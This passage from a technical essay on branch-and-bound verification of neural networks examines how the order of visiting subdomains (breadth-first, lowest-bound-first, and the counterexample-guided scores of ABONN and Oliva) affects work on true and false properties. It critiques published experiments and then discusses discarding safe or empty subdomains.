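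Batching reduces the effect of a bad ranking even when the frontier is larger than the batch. In the earlier example, subtree A has a bound of −0.7 but contains no counterexample, while subtree B contains one. Suppose B's bound is −0.2. Strict lowest-bound-first search splits seven subdomains in A before it reaches B. With a batch size of two, the verifier splits A and B together and finds the counterexample in the second round.

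Batching can waste work, because a batch includes subdomains that the strict order would not have chosen yet and might never have chosen. In minimisation this waste is limited, because every round splits the subdomain with the lowest bound, which any algorithm would have to split anyway, ties aside. A batched search therefore never needs more rounds than the strict search needs splits. If a round takes about as long as a single split, batching doesn't make the search slower. On a large network, one subdomain may already keep the GPU busy, and then a batch full of unnecessary subdomains slows the search.

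### The default order in α,β-CROWN

It is unclear from the published descriptions of α,β-CROWN which visiting order it uses by default. The most direct evidence is a function named Batch_Pick_Out_BFS, which selects subdomains in the main loop of Zhou and colleagues' method, a part of the verifier. "BFS" usually stands for breadth-first search, which would fit the "first come, first served" label that Fukuda, Zhang and their colleagues use. But it can also stand for best-first search, which would mean taking the lowest bounds first. Intelligent Control Lab's documentation for a different verifier, ModelVerification.jl, spells out the names of its search methods, breadth-first and depth-first.

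The MATLAB documentation does not resolve the question either. MathWorks lists settings for the batch size, the branching rule and when to run an attack that looks for counterexamples, but none for the visiting order, so someone who uses α,β-CROWN through this interface has no documented way to change it. The developers' ACAS Xu configuration, as MathWorks reproduces it, also does not set an order.

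The two readings of "BFS" describe different searches only when the frontier is too large to fit in one batch. A comparison on such problems needs to report the baseline's batch size and the rule that filled the batch. Without the batch size, a reader can't tell whether a new order failed to help because it ranks subdomains badly or because the verifier was processing all of them at once anyway.

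## The case for going where a counterexample is likely

Depth-first search saves solver state, and lowest-bound-first search raises the global bound quickly. Neither advantage matters much when the property is false, because the verifier then needs only one real counterexample. Counterexample-guided search therefore first explores the nodes that seem most likely to contain one.

Searching first where a counterexample is likely can greatly reduce the number of subdomains the verifier processes. Suppose the search tree has ten full levels, with 1,023 subdomains in all, and only one subdomain on the bottom level yields a counterexample. Breadth-first search processes the 511 subdomains above that level and, on average, half of the 512 on it, about 767 in total. With a perfect ranking, the verifier goes straight down the tree and bounds only the root and two children at each of the nine levels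 below it, 19 subdomains in total.

If the property is true, both searches process all 1,023 nodes. Fukuda et al. and Zhang et al. base their case on this difference between true and false properties. A good ranking can save most of the work when the property is false, and even a bad ranking adds almost no work when it is true. Adversarial attacks also look for counterexamples, but they test one input at a time and cannot prove that none exists.

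### The score

Fukuda and colleagues' verifier, ABONN, and Zhang and colleagues' verifier, Oliva, both appeared in 2025 and use the same score. For a subdomain with lower bound p, it is:

| Result of bounding the subdomain | Score |
|---|---|
| p is above 0, so the subdomain is safe | −∞ |
| p is below 0 and the candidate counterexample is real | +∞ |
| Anything else | λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · p/p_min |

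Depth is the number of splits between the root and the subdomain, and K is the number of ReLUs in the network. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and both verifiers set it to 0.5 by default. Neither definition explains p_min. Both papers give 0 to 1 as the range of the finite scores, which is consistent with p_min being the lowest bound anywhere in the tree. If bounds never fall from parent to child, the lowest bound is the root's.

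The bound term is there because p measures how badly the relaxation violates the property. The relaxation differs from the real network, but Fukuda and colleagues argue that the two are correlated, so a real violation is more likely when p is more negative.

The depth term reflects how much of a negative bound could be due to the relaxation. The bound is p = m − g, where m is the true minimum of f on the subdomain and g is the gap that the relaxation adds. Splitting usually shrinks g, so of two subdomains with the same p, the deeper one probably has the smaller g and therefore the lower m.

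A deeper subdomain has a tighter relaxation, so the candidate counterexample it produces is more likely to be real. The root's candidate is often spurious, even though the root contains every counterexample. Depth is not a sign that a subdomain contains a counterexample, unless the bound has stayed low, because a child can't contain a counterexample that its parent lacks.

The same ranking may help beyond a single run. In a 2025 tutorial at ASE, a software engineering conference, its developers applied it to incremental verification, which reuses earlier results after a change to the network, such as a repair.

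### Three ways to use the score

ABONN's one search rule and Oliva's two all start at the root and walk down the tree, choosing one of two children at each step, until they reach a subdomain that the verifier has not yet split. The verifier splits it, bounds and scores both children, and gives the parent the higher of the two scores. It repeats this update at every ancestor up to the root, so the value stored at any node is the best score among the open subdomains below it.

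The root's value also shows when to stop. It becomes +∞ as soon as the verifier finds a real counterexample anywhere, and −∞ once every subdomain is safe.

Oliva's simpler variant descends greedily, always entering the child with the higher value. A child's value comes from the best open subdomain below it, so the descent ends at the highest-scoring open subdomain in the tree. A priority queue sorted by score would give the same order, except for ties, which Zhang and colleagues break at random.

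**Monte Carlo tree search.** ABONN adapts a method best known from game-playing programs. Such programs often judge a position by playing random games from it, but ABONN uses the score instead, so its search is deterministic. At each step it enters the child with the larger value of

R + c · √(2 ln N / n),

where R is the child's stored value, N is the number of subdomains created so far in the parent's subtree, and n is the number in the child's. This formula is called UCB1. The square root is a bonus for neglected branches: it shrinks as the search works on a child and grows slowly while the search works on the child's sibling. Fukuda and colleagues include it because the score can be wrong. They set c to 0.2. With c = 0 the bonus disappears, and ABONN's rule becomes Oliva's greedy descent.

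**Simulated annealing.** Oliva's second variant adds randomness that fades during the run. At each step it computes an acceptance probability

Δ = exp((R_low − R_high) / T),

where R_low and R_high are the values of the two children and T is a "temperature". With probability Δ it picks a child by a fair coin toss, and otherwise it takes the child with the higher value. The worse child's chance is thus Δ/2, which is never more than a half. T starts at 1, and the verifier multiplies it by 0.99 before each walk from the root.

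Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for the randomness. Greedy descent can spend too long in a branch that scores well but contains no counterexample. And if one run fails, a run with another random seed searches the tree in a different order, whereas a deterministic rule would repeat the same failed search.

If the verifier has proved a subtree safe and its sibling is still open, none of the three rules re-enters the safe subtree. Its value is −∞, which no bonus can outweigh and which makes Δ equal to 0.

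As published, all three rules split one subdomain per walk. This suits the solver-based bounding in both papers' experiments, because each solver call takes far longer than the walk. A GPU verifier would have to take a batch of the highest-scoring subdomains instead.

### A worked example

Fukuda and colleagues illustrate ABONN on a small network with two inputs between 0 and 1. The property to verify is O + 2.5 > 0, where O is the output. The root has a lower bound of −2.7, and its candidate counterexample is spurious. Splitting the root gives children with lower bounds of −2.52 and −2.65, whose candidates are also spurious.

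Breadth-first search splits both children. Two of the four grandchildren are safe, with bounds of 0.23 and 0.24. Another has a bound of −0.75 and would need a further split. The last has a bound of −2 and yields a real counterexample. By then the search has visited seven subdomains.

ABONN ranks the two children before it splits either. If p_min is −2.7 and λ is 0.5, the bound term is 0.491 for the child at −2.65 and 0.467 for the one at −2.52. Their depths and bonuses are equal, so ABONN splits the child at −2.65 and finds the counterexample among its children, after visiting five subdomains instead of seven. In Zhang and colleagues' example, Oliva similarly puts a child at −2 ahead of one at −1.8, which also saves two visits.

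Lowest-bound-first search would have made the same choices in both examples, so the examples don't show any advantage over it. Even the saving over breadth-first search depends on the order in which the children happened to be queued. If the child at −2.65 had been first in the queue, breadth-first search would also have needed at most five visits.

### Ranking labels instead of subdomains

*Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to the wrong labels an image might receive. Its method checks each wrong label as a separate problem, starting with the one most likely to have a counterexample. Interval analysis gives a range for each label's output over all allowed inputs. If a wrong label s has the range [l_s, u_s] and the true label r has [l_r, u_r], their "affinity" is u_s − l_r. If u_s is below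 l_r, the affinity is set to −∞ and the verifier skips the label, because no allowed input can receive it. In the paper's worked example, the true label's range is [1, 14], and the wrong labels have ranges of [4, 24], [−4, 8] and [−11, 0]. The affinities are 23, 7 and −∞, so the verifier checks the first wrong label, then the second, and skips the third.

This is also lowest-bound-first search, applied to labels. The true label's margin over s is at least l_r − u_s, which is the negative of the affinity, so the label with the highest affinity has the lowest margin bound. Because l_r is the same for every wrong label, only u_s affects the order. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had already sorted labels by u_s in *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels*.

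Guo and colleagues tested the ranking on six networks with 100 images of handwritten digits. In most settings, labels ranked near the top had counterexamples more often than those ranked lower. In one setting, the fourth label had them more often than the first, which the researchers attributed to loose interval bounds.

Their largest speedups came mainly from skipping labels. With the verifier DeepZ, the time saved was up to 218 times the new running time. With Neurify, it was at most 4.55 times the new running time, and they attribute this gain to the ordering alone because Neurify already skips impossible labels.

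### A blend of two older orders

The ABONN and Oliva score combines two search orders that verifiers already used. When λ = 0, the score reduces to p/p_min. Since p_min is the same for every subdomain, the subdomain with the lowest bound scores highest, and greedy descent is lowest-bound-first search.

With λ = 1, only the depth/K term remains, so greedy descent takes the deepest open subdomain. The newest open subdomains are also the deepest, so this is depth-first search with a random choice of which child to enter first.

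On a large network, the depth term can contribute much less than the bound term at the default of 0.5, although Fukuda and colleagues describe this setting as aiming at a balance between the two. The verifier divides depth by the total number of ReLUs, so in a network with 6,244 ReLUs, a subdomain 20 splits deep gets 0.5 × 20/6,244, or about 0.0016, from the depth term. The bound term can contribute up to 0.5.

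The next table repeats this calculation for the five networks that Zhang and colleagues tested Oliva on. The last column gives the difference in bounds that cancels a 20-level difference in depth, as a share of the size of p_min. The figures follow from the published formula and are not experimental results.

| Network | ReLUs | Depth term at depth 20 | Difference in bounds that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
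| MNIST, two layers of 256 | 512 | 0.0195 | 3.9% |
| MNIST, four layers of 256 | 1,024 | 0.0098 | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 3,172 | 0.0032 | 0.63% |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 6,244 | 0.0016 | 0.32% |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 6,756 | 0.0015 | 0.30% |

On the three larger networks, depth affects the order only of subdomains whose bounds are almost equal, so greedy descent at the default setting is very close to lowest-bound-first search. Even 500 nested splits would add only 0.04 to the score on the Wide network. λ would have to be about 0.997 there for 20 levels of depth to count as much as the whole range of the bound term. Dividing depth by the greatest depth reached so far, instead of by K, would come closer to the intended balance.

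Both papers report that λ = 0.5 worked best among the values they tried. On a large network, the depth term can explain an advantage over λ = 0 only if near-ties between bounds are common or if breaking a few of them differently changes the rest of the search.

### How much the exploration terms change

The two rules that explore can depart much further from lowest-bound-first order. In the earlier example, subtree A (bound −0.7, rising by 0.2 with each split) contains no counterexample, and subtree B (bound −0.2) contains one. Suppose the root's bound is −0.9, so p_min is −0.9, and the network has 6,244 ReLUs, so depth hardly matters.

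Greedy descent splits seven subdomains in A before it moves to B, just as lowest-bound-first search does. ABONN splits only two. The best open subdomain in A then still scores 0.28, and B scores 0.11. But A's subtree holds five subdomains and B's only one, so A's bonus is 0.18 and B's is 0.39. The totals are 0.45 for A and 0.51 for B, so ABONN moves to B.

The bonus also limits how long ABONN can leave a branch unexplored. At the default settings on a network of this size, the two children's stored values can differ by little more than 0.5. Once one child's subtree has grown to about 65 subdomains, the difference in bonuses exceeds that. The next time ABONN reaches their parent, it must try the other child, however poor that child's stored value, unless the verifier has already proved that child safe. So ABONN is better described as a compromise between lowest-bound-first and breadth-first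 search.

Simulated annealing begins by choosing almost at random. At its first choice between A and B, it has a 38% chance of entering B, and on average it splits between one and two subdomains in A before it does so. The temperature then falls with each walk:

| Walks so far | Temperature | Chance of entering the worse child if the values differ by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 38% |
| 300 | 0.05 | 7% |
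| 500 | 0.007 | practically zero |

Each walk adds two subdomains, so the search takes several hundred walks to become greedy. In more than half of Zhang and colleagues' test problems, the breadth-first baseline built a tree of between 50 and 1,000 subdomains, which takes about 25 to 500 walks. In a run that ends after 100 walks, the choices are still largely random. Random walks from the root reach shallow subdomains more often than deep ones, so the random phase loosely resembles breadth-first search.

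The example favours exploration because the counterexample lies just below a subdomain with a mediocre score. If the counterexample lay deep inside A, visiting B would only delay finding it.

### Whether a low bound is a good guide

The argument is weakest where it infers a likely counterexample from a low bound. A very negative p may only mean that the gap g is large. In the two-ReLU network from the start, with interval bounds, the false property "y is above −3.5" and λ = 0.5, the empty subdomain "a on, b on" scores 1, the highest finite score possible, while the subdomain that contains the witness scores 0.57.

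Zhang and colleagues support the step by assuming that the bounding method is monotone, so that a smaller set of real outputs always gets a smaller relaxation. This guarantees that bounds never fall from parent to child. But the search has to compare subdomains in different branches, where neither set of outputs has to contain the other. Under this assumption, the gap g can still be small in one branch and large in another, in which case the branch with the lower bound may be the one without a counterexample.

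A good order would also weigh the likelihood of finding a counterexample against the work needed to search for it. Suppose one subdomain has a 60% chance of containing a counterexample but takes 1,000 splits to search, and another has a 10% chance and takes ten splits. It is better to start with the second, because its chance per split is 1%, compared with 0.06% for the first. The score has no term for the work remaining in a subdomain. Depth could partly account for it, since a deeper subdomain has fewer ReLUs left to split, but at the default setting depth has almost no effect on the score for a large network.

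## When the order of visits changes the amount of work

Fukuda et al. and Zhang et al. each argue that their search order saves work on false properties and adds almost none on true ones. The claim about true properties has a short proof under three conditions. Real verifiers sometimes violate these conditions, and then the order can affect the amount of work on true properties too.

### The same tree in every order

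Suppose a verifier works like this:

1. It discards a subdomain if the lower bound is above 0 and splits it otherwise.
2. The lower bound depends only on the subdomain's own constraints.
3. The choice of split also depends only on those constraints.

Suppose also that the verifier recognises empty subdomains and that its bounds are exact once every ReLU is fixed, so the search always ends. Then, if the property is true, the verifier processes the same subdomains whatever order it visits them in.

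To prove this, we can define a tree T without running a search or specifying an order of visits. T starts with the root, and whenever a subdomain in T is neither safe nor empty, we add the children that the branching rule gives it.

The verifier never processes a subdomain outside T. It starts at the root, which is in T, and creates new subdomains only by splitting one that is neither safe nor empty. If such a subdomain is in T, its children are too.

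The verifier also processes every subdomain in T. It processes the root, and each time it splits a subdomain, it adds both children to the frontier. A subdomain leaves the frontier only by being processed, and since there is no counterexample to end the run early, the verifier stops only when the frontier is empty. The processed subdomains are therefore exactly those in T.

For example, verifying the true property "y is above −5" of the two-ReLU network takes five subdomains in any order. The proof also covers batches, because it doesn't depend on how many subdomains the verifier takes at a time. It still holds when a bound starts from the parent's slopes, because a subdomain has the same ancestors in every order.

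The result is about the number of subdomains, so a depth-first solver that reuses its tableau may still finish sooner.

### Where the conditions fail

If the threshold falls during the run, pruning depends on the order of visits, so the threshold has to stay fixed at 0, as it does in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019).

When the property is false, the argument fails at a different step. The verifier stops at the first real counterexample, so it may process only a small part of T, and the order of visits determines which part.

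Subdomains can also share information. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) verifies that a classifier keeps its label when an attacker changes a few pixels. Some of its subdomains fix which pixels change. The subdomain for pixels 1 and 3 lies inside both the subdomain for pixel 1 and the one for pixel 3, so it is safe if either of those is safe. The verifier therefore finishes all the single pixels before it starts on pairs. A depth-first search that went straight from pixel 1 to the pair would have to bound the pair, because it would not have checked pixel 3 yet. Learned clauses can make the order matter in a similar way.

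The branching rule may depend on the history of the run, for example by choosing ReLUs whose earlier splits raised the bound most. Depth-first and breadth-first runs will then have split on different ReLUs by the time they reach the same subdomain, so they may split it differently and build different trees below it.

Time limits are a subtler exception. If every subdomain takes equally long, verifying a true property takes the same total time in any order, so the order doesn't affect whether a run finishes within the limit. It does affect what an unfinished run has proved. This matters for the algorithm in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), which computes upper and lower bounds on a probability and in each round processes the branches that contain the most probability. Suppose three open branches contain 50%, 30% and 20%. Settling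 the largest first leaves 50 percentage points undecided, compared with 80 if the smallest is settled first.

### What a wrong choice costs

Now suppose the property is false. The frontier has eight subdomains, each the root of a subtree with 1,000 nodes, and only one subtree contains a counterexample. The verifier finishes each subtree before it starts another.

A search that picks the subtrees in random order explores between zero and seven wrong ones first, with each number equally likely. It therefore searches 3.5 wrong subtrees on average, which wastes 3,500 nodes. A perfect ranking wastes none, and the worst possible ranking wastes 7,000. A ranking that puts the right subtree first in half of cases, and is equally likely to put it in any later position in the other half, wastes 2,000 on average.

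The order matters less when counterexamples are common. A random order wastes 2,000 nodes on average when two of the eight subtrees contain counterexamples, and 800 when four do. A good ranking is therefore most useful on problems where counterexamples exist but are rare.

Breadth-first search does worse than a random order if the counterexample is deep. If the subtrees are full binary trees and the counterexample is on the bottom level, breadth-first search processes about three quarters of every subtree, as in the earlier ten-level tree. About 5,250 of the nodes it processes are in the seven subtrees that don't contain the counterexample. A new order can therefore outperform breadth-first search without ranking subdomains any better than chance.

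True properties limit how much a better order can speed up a whole benchmark. If a verifier spends half its total running time on them, even an order that finds every counterexample instantly will only halve the total.

### What the experiments found

Fukuda and colleagues tested ABONN on 552 problems, and Zhang and colleagues tested Oliva on 690. Both experiments used five image classifiers, two for handwritten digits (MNIST) and three for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The verifiers had 1,000 seconds per problem on a machine with an 8-core processor and 16 GB of memory.

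The main baseline in each paper used the same bounding method and branching rule as the new verifier but visited the oldest open subdomain first. This is a good design because it isolates the effect of the visiting order. The next table shows how many problems each verifier solved in Fukuda and colleagues' experiment.

| Network | Problems | Breadth-first | α,β-CROWN | ABONN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
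| MNIST, two layers | 112 | 95 | 96 | 92 |
| MNIST, four layers | 104 | 59 | 43 | 57 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 115 | 27 | 32 | 106 |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 120 | 23 | 40 | 67 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 101 | 26 | 38 | 75 |

ABONN solved almost four times as many problems as breadth-first search on the Base network and nearly three times as many on the other two CIFAR-10 networks. On MNIST it solved slightly fewer.

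The MNIST differences are too small to mean much, because results can vary between identical runs. On one set of 70 problems, without parallel processing, Deng and colleagues' verifier solved 15 in one run and 18 in another. A competing verifier solved 18 and then 12, which reversed the comparison. They attribute the variation to timing noise in how both tools plan their splits. ABONN doesn't have this source of noise, but any verifier can gain or lose a few problems that finish close to the time limit.

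The average times in Fukuda and colleagues' paper are harder to interpret than the solved counts. α,β-CROWN failed on 16 of the two-layer MNIST problems but averaged 19.5 seconds there. If each failure had counted as 1,000 seconds, the average would have been at least 143 seconds, so either the average leaves out failures or those runs stopped early for some other reason.

Zhang and colleagues compared both variants of Oliva with three other verifiers. The last column gives the greedy variant's median speedup over the first-in-first-out baseline.

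| Network | Problems | First-in-first-out | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Oliva, greedy | Oliva, annealing | Median speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two layers | 100 | 96 | 87 | 99 | 95 | 99 | 1.04 |
| MNIST, four layers | 78 | 65 | 44 | 54 | 67 | 53 | 1.10 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 173 | 42 | 58 | 70 | 154 | 159 | 6.93 |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 143 | 33 | 55 | 55 | 92 | 87 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 196 | 40 | 63 | 65 | 131 | 112 | 2.95 |

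Greedy Oliva solved 271 problems that the baseline did not, and missed eight that the baseline solved. Across all the networks, the median speedup was 2.21 for the greedy variant and 2.18 for the annealing variant, and the mean speedups were 7.27 and 7.57. The means are much higher than the medians because a few problems had very large speedups.

The greedy variant's speedups on individual problems ranged from 0.02 to 80.97. At 0.02, Oliva was about 50 times slower than the baseline. Oliva's runs stopped at 1,000 seconds, so the baseline needed at most about 25 seconds on that problem. One would expect this result if the property was false and the oldest subdomains happened to lead quickly to a counterexample. The annealing variant also solved 12 fewer problems than the baseline on the four-layer MNIST network. A new order is therefore sure to do little harm only when the property is true.

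### Certified and falsified problems

In theory, the gains should come from false properties, and the results mostly agree. Zhang and colleagues found that Oliva and the baseline took about the same time on certified problems. On falsified problems, greedy Oliva's median speedup was about 2.5× on the Base network and about 3× on Deep.

These figures seem to conflict with the overall median of 6.93 on Base, probably because the breakdown of falsified problems covers only those that both verifiers solved, while the overall figure includes problems on which the baseline ran out of time. The baseline solved only 42 of the 173 Base problems, so the median problem is probably one that it did not finish. The largest speedups occur where the baseline's time is close to 1,000 seconds. If the baseline had not finished by then, the real speedup is larger than reported, by an unknown amount.

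Oliva's greedy variant solved 112 more Base problems than the baseline, about two thirds of the benchmark. If one of these properties were true, the baseline would have needed the same number of subdomains to prove it and would have finished at about the same time. So nearly all of the 112 should be false properties, unless the code breaks one of the conditions for order independence. On a benchmark with mostly true properties, the same order would have solved far fewer extra problems.

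Many verifiers try a quick attack before they start to split. The results give some evidence that such an attack would not have found most of these counterexamples. Zhang and colleagues ran NeuralSAT with a random attack at the start, and it still solved only 70 of the Base problems, though a stronger attack might have done better.

Fukuda and colleagues found that on the two-layer MNIST network, ABONN's times on falsified problems varied less than the baseline's, and on certified problems the two were almost the same. On CIFAR-10 Deep, the baseline used its full 1,000 seconds on many falsified problems that ABONN solved much faster. But ABONN was also faster on certified problems there, which the order-independence result does not predict.

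### The unexpected gain on true properties

Fukuda and colleagues conclude that ABONN must have visited fewer subdomains on these certified problems. They conjecture that the order of its visits helped the branching rule, DeepSplit, choose better ReLUs to split.

I don't think the published algorithm supports this. In ABONN's pseudocode, the bounding method and the branching rule take only the network, the property and the constraints added so far as input. The baseline uses the same two components. If the code matches the pseudocode, all the conditions of the proof hold and both verifiers must build the same tree.

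The description of DeepSplit doesn't suggest a dependence on history either. Henriksen and Lomuscio's *DEEPSPLIT* scores a split by its indirect effect on the relaxations of successor nodes, which are units later in the network, not subdomains visited later. The rule can therefore compute this effect from the current subdomain alone.

The gain could have other explanations. The code may keep information between subdomains that the pseudocode leaves out, in which case the conjecture could be right. The two programs may take different amounts of time per subdomain, perhaps because of how they store the tree or call the solver. Some of the gain could also be noise.

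Counting subdomains would help distinguish these explanations. If both verifiers process the same number of subdomains on a certified problem, the gain comes from the time per subdomain. If the numbers differ, the order has changed the bounds or the splits. Fukuda and colleagues report only times for this comparison.

### How much credit the score deserves

The experiments show that first-in-first-out order is a poor way to look for counterexamples. They give much weaker evidence that the counterexample score is better than other simple orders, because neither paper's main comparison includes lowest-bound-first or depth-first search.

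Zhang and colleagues' test of the weight λ partly fills this gap. They ran greedy Oliva on 25 problems from the Wide network, with values of λ from 0 to 1. The baseline had solved 13 of these and failed on the other 12. The average speedup over the baseline ranged from 3.39 to 4.69, peaking at λ = 0.5.

The two extremes, lowest-bound-first at λ = 0 and depth-first at λ = 1, were therefore at least 3.39 times faster than the baseline on average. Zhang and colleagues take the results as evidence that depth and the lower bound are both useful for choosing the next node. But most of the gain seems to come from abandoning first-in-first-out order, as the calculation with deep counterexamples would suggest.

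The difference between 3.39 and 4.69 may be due to chance. With 25 problems, increasing a single speedup from 10 to 42.5 would raise the average by 1.3, and speedups on the Wide network went as high as 68. The depth term also barely affects the order on this network at λ = 0.5.

The exploration terms made little difference on average. Fukuda and colleagues found that their default bonus did best on two of the three networks tested and slightly worse than no bonus on the third. Annealing Oliva at its default cooling rate had a mean speed 0.94 times that of the greedy variant and solved 29 fewer problems overall, although its median speed was better.

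Zhang and colleagues report one advantage of randomness. They compared the annealing version of Oliva with ABONN on 34 false properties, and on many of the harder ones, repeated runs of Oliva found a counterexample where ABONN failed. On one property, ABONN failed even when they let it run past the time limit. But the comparison gives Oliva more time overall, because each repeated run gets a fresh 1,000 seconds. A fair test would give ABONN the same total time on every property.

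### The hardware and the choice of problems

The comparison with α,β-CROWN is weak evidence about the effect of visiting order, because α,β-CROWN also uses a different bounding method and, in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a different branching rule. It relies on a GPU for much of its speed, and neither paper lists a GPU among its hardware. Beating α,β-CROWN on an 8-core processor does not show that Oliva or ABONN would beat it on a GPU.

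On a GPU, a better order might also have had less effect on these networks. Ren and colleagues recorded α,β-CROWN's trees on the same five architectures and give sizes of 163 to 2,535 subdomains, depending on the network. The figure for Base is 896, and a complete tree of that size has fewer than 450 splits. For more than 400 subdomains to be waiting for a split, the verifier must already have made at least 400 splits, so the total would exceed 800. A batch of 400 would therefore always hold every subdomain that still needs splitting, and the order would have no effect. Individual trees can be much larger than these figures, and harder problems would leave more room for a good order.

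Zhang and colleagues' choice of problems also matters. For each image, they searched between 0 and 16/255 for a size of pixel change at which the baseline needed more than one subdomain. They started at 8/255, then tried a larger change if the baseline proved the property at the root and a smaller one if it found a counterexample there.

Every order starts at the root, so problems that end there can't favour one order over another, and removing them makes sense in a study of visiting order. But removing them also makes the average gain larger than it would be on an ordinary benchmark, and it leaves problems that are neither easy to prove nor easy to falsify. Counterexamples are probably rare in those problems, which is when a good order helps most.

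Other benchmarks contain many problems that need no search. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports a median of zero branches for every method it tested on one MNIST network, so the visiting order could not have made a difference on at least half of those problems.

Fukuda and colleagues say only that they chose problems that were neither too easy nor too hard, and they cite the sizes of the baseline's trees as support. If they selected problems by those sizes, the selection could have favoured ABONN, because removing problems that the baseline solved quickly would remove some on which breadth-first order happened to work well.

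### Comparisons from 2026

Recent work has mostly changed parts of the search other than the order of visits. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) compares its rule for choosing ReLUs with a random choice. On ACAS Xu, the rule solved 67 problems, while random choice solved 44. On one MNIST benchmark, the rule reduced the average number of subdomains from 117.6 to 67.3.

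BMiner, a verifier by Ren and colleagues, skips some levels of the search tree. Bounds usually rise along a path, so BMiner splits several ReLUs at once and jumps ahead to estimate where the bound will pass 0. If it jumps too far, it searches back for the boundary. On 500 problems, this reduced average verification time by 17% to 30%, depending on the method and network. Skipping levels can help with true properties because it avoids bounding some subdomains that any verifier that splits one ReLU at a time would have to process.

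*E-Globe* (2026) argues that order matters and recommends exploring the subdomains closest to the true minimum first. But it uses what it calls the conventional rule, based on lower bounds, and does not test it against another order. It cites Wang and colleagues' 2021 paper for this rule. Because α,β-CROWN builds on that paper, the citation is some evidence that α,β-CROWN explores the subdomains with the lowest bounds first, and that "BFS" in its code stands for best-first.

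No large study seems to have compared depth-first, lowest-bound-first and counterexample-guided order inside a single verifier yet. Oliva's code would be a convenient place to start, since Zhang and colleagues have published it and reviewers evaluated it for ECOOP 2025, a programming conference. Running it with λ at 0, 0.5 and 1 on all 690 problems would compare the three orders with the same bounds and splits. Reporting the number of subdomains for each problem, separately for true and false properties, would also test whether the counts match the order-independence result.

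## Discarding subdomains that are safe or empty

If a property is true, a better visiting order usually doesn't reduce the number of subdomains. To save work, the verifier has to discard subdomains before they produce large subtrees. It can discard a subdomain if the lower bound on f is above 0 or if no input satisfies the split constraints.

Discarding a subdomain as safe is sound by the definition of a lower bound. Discarding an empty subdomain is sound because it has no inputs, so it can't contain a counterexample, however low its computed bound is.

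The second reason is an extreme case of the first. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) follows the usual convention that the minimum over an empty set is +∞. A bounding method that took full account of the split constraints would therefore return +∞ for an empty subdomain, and the verifier would need no separate test for emptiness. But the fastest bounding methods ignore those constraints.

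A single test can also cover both cases. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* points out that the verifier can skip computing the lower bound and check whether the relaxation allows any output below 0. If it doesn't, the subdomain is either safe or empty and can be discarded without determining which. *Learning to Split* (2025) gives a small example where a counterexample needs an output y of at most −0.5. Turning one ReLU off contradicts this condition, so the solver drops that branch without another split.

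If a subdomain's relaxation is empty, the subdomain is empty too, because the relaxation includes everything the network can do there. Testing the relaxation for emptiness therefore never discards a real input. The test can miss an empty subdomain while some ReLUs are still unstable, because the relaxation may contain points that no real input produces.

### The empty subdomain in the two-ReLU network

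Interval bounds on the two-ReLU network introduced at the start left one subdomain open for the true property "y is above −5". That subdomain, "a on, b on", is empty, but its lower bound on f was −2 and it had no ReLU left to split.

A linear program includes both splits as constraints: s ≥ 0 and −s − 1 ≥ 0. Adding them gives −1 ≥ 0, which is impossible. The solver reports that the constraints are infeasible, so the verifier discards the subdomain. This leaves the frontier empty, which proves the property.

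Bound propagation with linear functions would also close this subdomain, but only by luck. With both ReLUs on, y = −s − (−s − 1) = 1, so f = 6. If the output were y = a − b instead, the real network's output would never be below −3, but the formula with both ReLUs on would be y = 2s + 1. Propagation would minimise this over the whole range of s, from −4 to 4, and get −7. No real input belongs to an empty subdomain, so the minimum of its formula can be far below any output of the network.

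### Why bound propagation alone is incomplete

Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound is incomplete if its bound propagation ignores split constraints, even after it has split every ReLU. *Closing the Loop* explains that plain propagation bounds each unit independently, so it can't use a constraint on one unit when it bounds another.

The proof is a counterexample with one input x in [−1, 1]. Two ReLUs both receive x, and the output is their difference, f = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). This is always 0, so the property f ≥ 0 is true. Splitting both ReLUs gives four subdomains:

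| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Inputs | Formula for f | Bound from propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x ≥ 0 | x − x | 0 |
| off | off | x < 0 | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| off | on | none | −x | −1 |
| on | off | none | x | −1 |

The two empty subdomains keep a bound of −1. No ReLU is left to split, so nothing can raise the bound, and the verifier never proves the property.

The second theorem is that the search becomes complete if linear programming detects every empty leaf (a leaf is a subdomain with no unstable ReLU left).

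1. With N unstable ReLUs there are at most 2ᴺ leaves, and together they cover the whole input region.
2. In a leaf, the input of every ReLU is a linear function of x. The split constraints are therefore linear, and a linear program can decide exactly whether any input satisfies them.
3. Discarding the empty leaves removes no inputs, so the remaining leaves still cover the region.
4. On each remaining leaf f is linear, so the verifier can find its exact minimum. The smallest of these is the minimum of f over the region.

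The fourth step requires more than the theorem assumes. Xu and colleagues argue that bound propagation finds the exact minimum on a non-empty leaf, but propagation that ignores split constraints minimises over the whole input region. For example, f = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.3 has a true minimum of 0.3 on [−1, 1]. After the verifier splits both ReLUs, one leaf has both on, and f = x + 0.3 there. Propagation minimises this over all of [−1, 1] and gets −0.7, at x = −1. The leaf isn't empty, so an emptiness test doesn't close it either.

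This is easy to fix, because the linear program that tests the leaf can also minimise f on it. Here it uses the constraint x ≥ 0 and returns 0.3. Xu and colleagues' algorithm uses its linear-programming step both to compute bounds and to find empty subdomains, so the gap is in the theorem's statement, not in the verifier.

Their design calls the solver only when further splits no longer improve the propagated bounds or no ReLU is left to split. In the experiments, the verifier called it when the frontier reached 12,000 subdomains, then solved a linear program for each subdomain in turn.

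### Re-checking the parent

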